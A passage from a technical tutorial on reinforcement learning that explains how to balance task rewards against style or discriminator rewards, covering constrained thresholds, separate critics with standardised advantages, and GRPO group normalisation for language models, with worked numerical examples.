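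The designer still has to choose α. For the arm, α = 1 made the agent ignore the demonstrations, 0.9 gave a mixture, and 0.8 let it follow them fully. Wen and colleagues used 0.9 for the arm and the humanoid but 0.7 for the four-legged robot. A percentage is easier to interpret than c, but its effect depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. For example, adding 1 to the task reward at every step adds 100 to the return at γ = 0.99. A best return of 100 becomes 200, so an α of 0.9 allows a loss of 20 instead of 10, although the task is the same. If penalties make the best return negative, say −10, an α of 0.9 sets the minimum at −9, which is higher than any return the agent has reached.

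The minimum also applies to the task reward as a whole. ANYmal-D's task reward includes penalties for torque, energy use and unwanted contacts as well as terms for following commands, so the robot could track its commanded speed less accurately and make up the difference by reducing its penalties. Because the best known value never falls, one estimate that is too high by chance can also leave the minimum permanently too high. At α = 0.9, an overestimate of more than 11% makes the minimum unattainable.

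A more basic limitation is that the method relies on the task reward being correct. In the traffic example, the first step would teach the agent to block the on-ramp, and the constraint would then require it to keep at least 90% of the reward it got by doing so. When the task reward may have loopholes, the constraint should instead limit the distance from the demonstrations, as in Jing and colleagues' method. Another weakness, which Wen and colleagues note, is that their method does not separate the useful features of a demonstration from the harmful ones.

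### Separate value functions

Step 3 of the constrained method, which computes separate advantages for each reward, is also useful without the constraint. Most reinforcement learning algorithms for robots train a critic, a network that estimates future reward, alongside the policy. Normally one critic predicts the weighted sum of the rewards. *Composite Motion Learning with Task Control* (2023) instead trains one critic for each reward. Its animated characters combine several partial-body motions with a task. According to the paper, a policy trained on a simple sum may keep collecting reward from the easy motions and neglect a difficult one.

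With a separate critic for each reward, the designer can standardise each set of advantages before weighting and adding them, by subtracting the set's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the discriminator advantages in a batch have a standard deviation of 5 and the task advantages 0.02. In a plain sum with equal weights, the variation from the discriminator is 250 times larger. After standardising, both have a standard deviation of 1, so the weights reflect the importance the designer intended, and multiplying the task reward by 1,000 makes no difference. Separate critics would change little without this step, because the advantage of a sum of rewards is the sum of their advantages, so perfect separate critics would give the same update as a perfect single critic.

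*FMP* uses this scheme for humanoid robots, with separate critics for task, style and smooth actions. It gives the same reason, that the weights no longer depend on the scale or density of the rewards. This matters most for its tennis task, where the reward for hitting the ball is nonzero only within about 0.1 seconds of contact, while the robot receives the style reward at every step.

But balanced weights cannot make up for an uninformative style reward. In a tennis comparison that included ordinary adversarial training, policies whose discriminator received only the motion hit 3% of balls. When the discriminator also received the hitting target, which includes the time left until contact, they hit 59%. Without the target, a well-formed swing at the wrong moment still looks natural, so the discriminator has no basis for scoring it lower. The comparison varied the style reward, not how the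 rewards were combined, so it does not measure the benefit of separate critics.

Standardising means that c is no longer constant. With equal weights, the effective c is the standard deviation of the task advantages divided by that of the discriminator advantages. In the example, c is 0.02/5 = 0.004. If the standard deviations later become 2 for the task advantages and 0.5 for the discriminator advantages, c rises to 4, a thousand times higher. The agent therefore does not maximise any fixed weighted sum of the two rewards, and results that assume a constant c, such as the limit on how much a penalty can reduce the task reward, no longer apply directly.

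The method also works worst when the agent has never succeeded. The true task advantages are then all zero, so the estimated ones contain only the critic's errors. Standardising scales these errors up to the same size as the real signal from the discriminator. Adding a constant to the standard deviation before dividing prevents this if the constant is large compared with the critic's errors. It must also be small compared with real task advantages, so the right value still depends on the scale of the reward.

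### Group normalisation in language models

GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, standardises rewards within each group:

advantage = (reward − group average)/(group standard deviation).

Suppose the reward is the verifier's 0 or 1 plus c × D. If every answer in a group passes, the 1s cancel when the algorithm subtracts the average. What remains is c × (D − average D), divided by c × the standard deviation of D. The c cancels too. For four correct answers:

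| D | Reward at c = 1 | Reward at c = 0.001 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 1.48 | 1.00048 | −1.41 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00050 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00050 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 1.52 | 1.00052 | 1.41 |

Differences in D alone determine the update, however small c is, and a difference of 0.02 has as much effect as a difference of 0.5 would. If two of the four answers had failed, the standard deviation would be about 0.5, and at c = 0.001 a difference of 0.02 in D would change the advantage by only 0.00004.

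The discriminator's influence therefore grows as the model improves. With groups of eight answers, every answer passes in 0.4% of groups at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 90%, and 92% at 99%. If a designer picks a small c based on the start of training, the discriminator may determine most updates by the end.

This can be what the designer wants. With a small c, correctness determines the ranking whenever answers differ in correctness, and style matters only among equally correct answers. If optimizing for style starts to cause mistakes, more groups contain both correct and incorrect answers, and the verifier's reward dominates again. This works only if D measures a quality worth training for. When the answers are equally good and the discriminator's scores differ by chance or because of length, the model receives a full-sized update towards noise.

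Groups in which every answer fails are riskier. If the rewards are added, c cancels in these groups too, so the model learns to produce wrong answers in the right style, like the short guesses of Li, Woo and colleagues' models. Multiplying the rewards removes the signal from these groups and needs no c. But when every answer passes, the product is D, and the update is the same as in the table.

A small c keeps the advantages small if the algorithm only subtracts the average and doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. At c = 0.001, the advantages in the table would then lie between −0.00002 and 0.00002. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts has a similar effect, as long as the batch contains both right and wrong answers. The algorithm can also add a constant to the group's standard deviation before dividing. With a constant of 0.01, the largest advantage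 in the table falls from 1.41 to 0.002 at c = 0.001, but only to 0.83 at c = 1.
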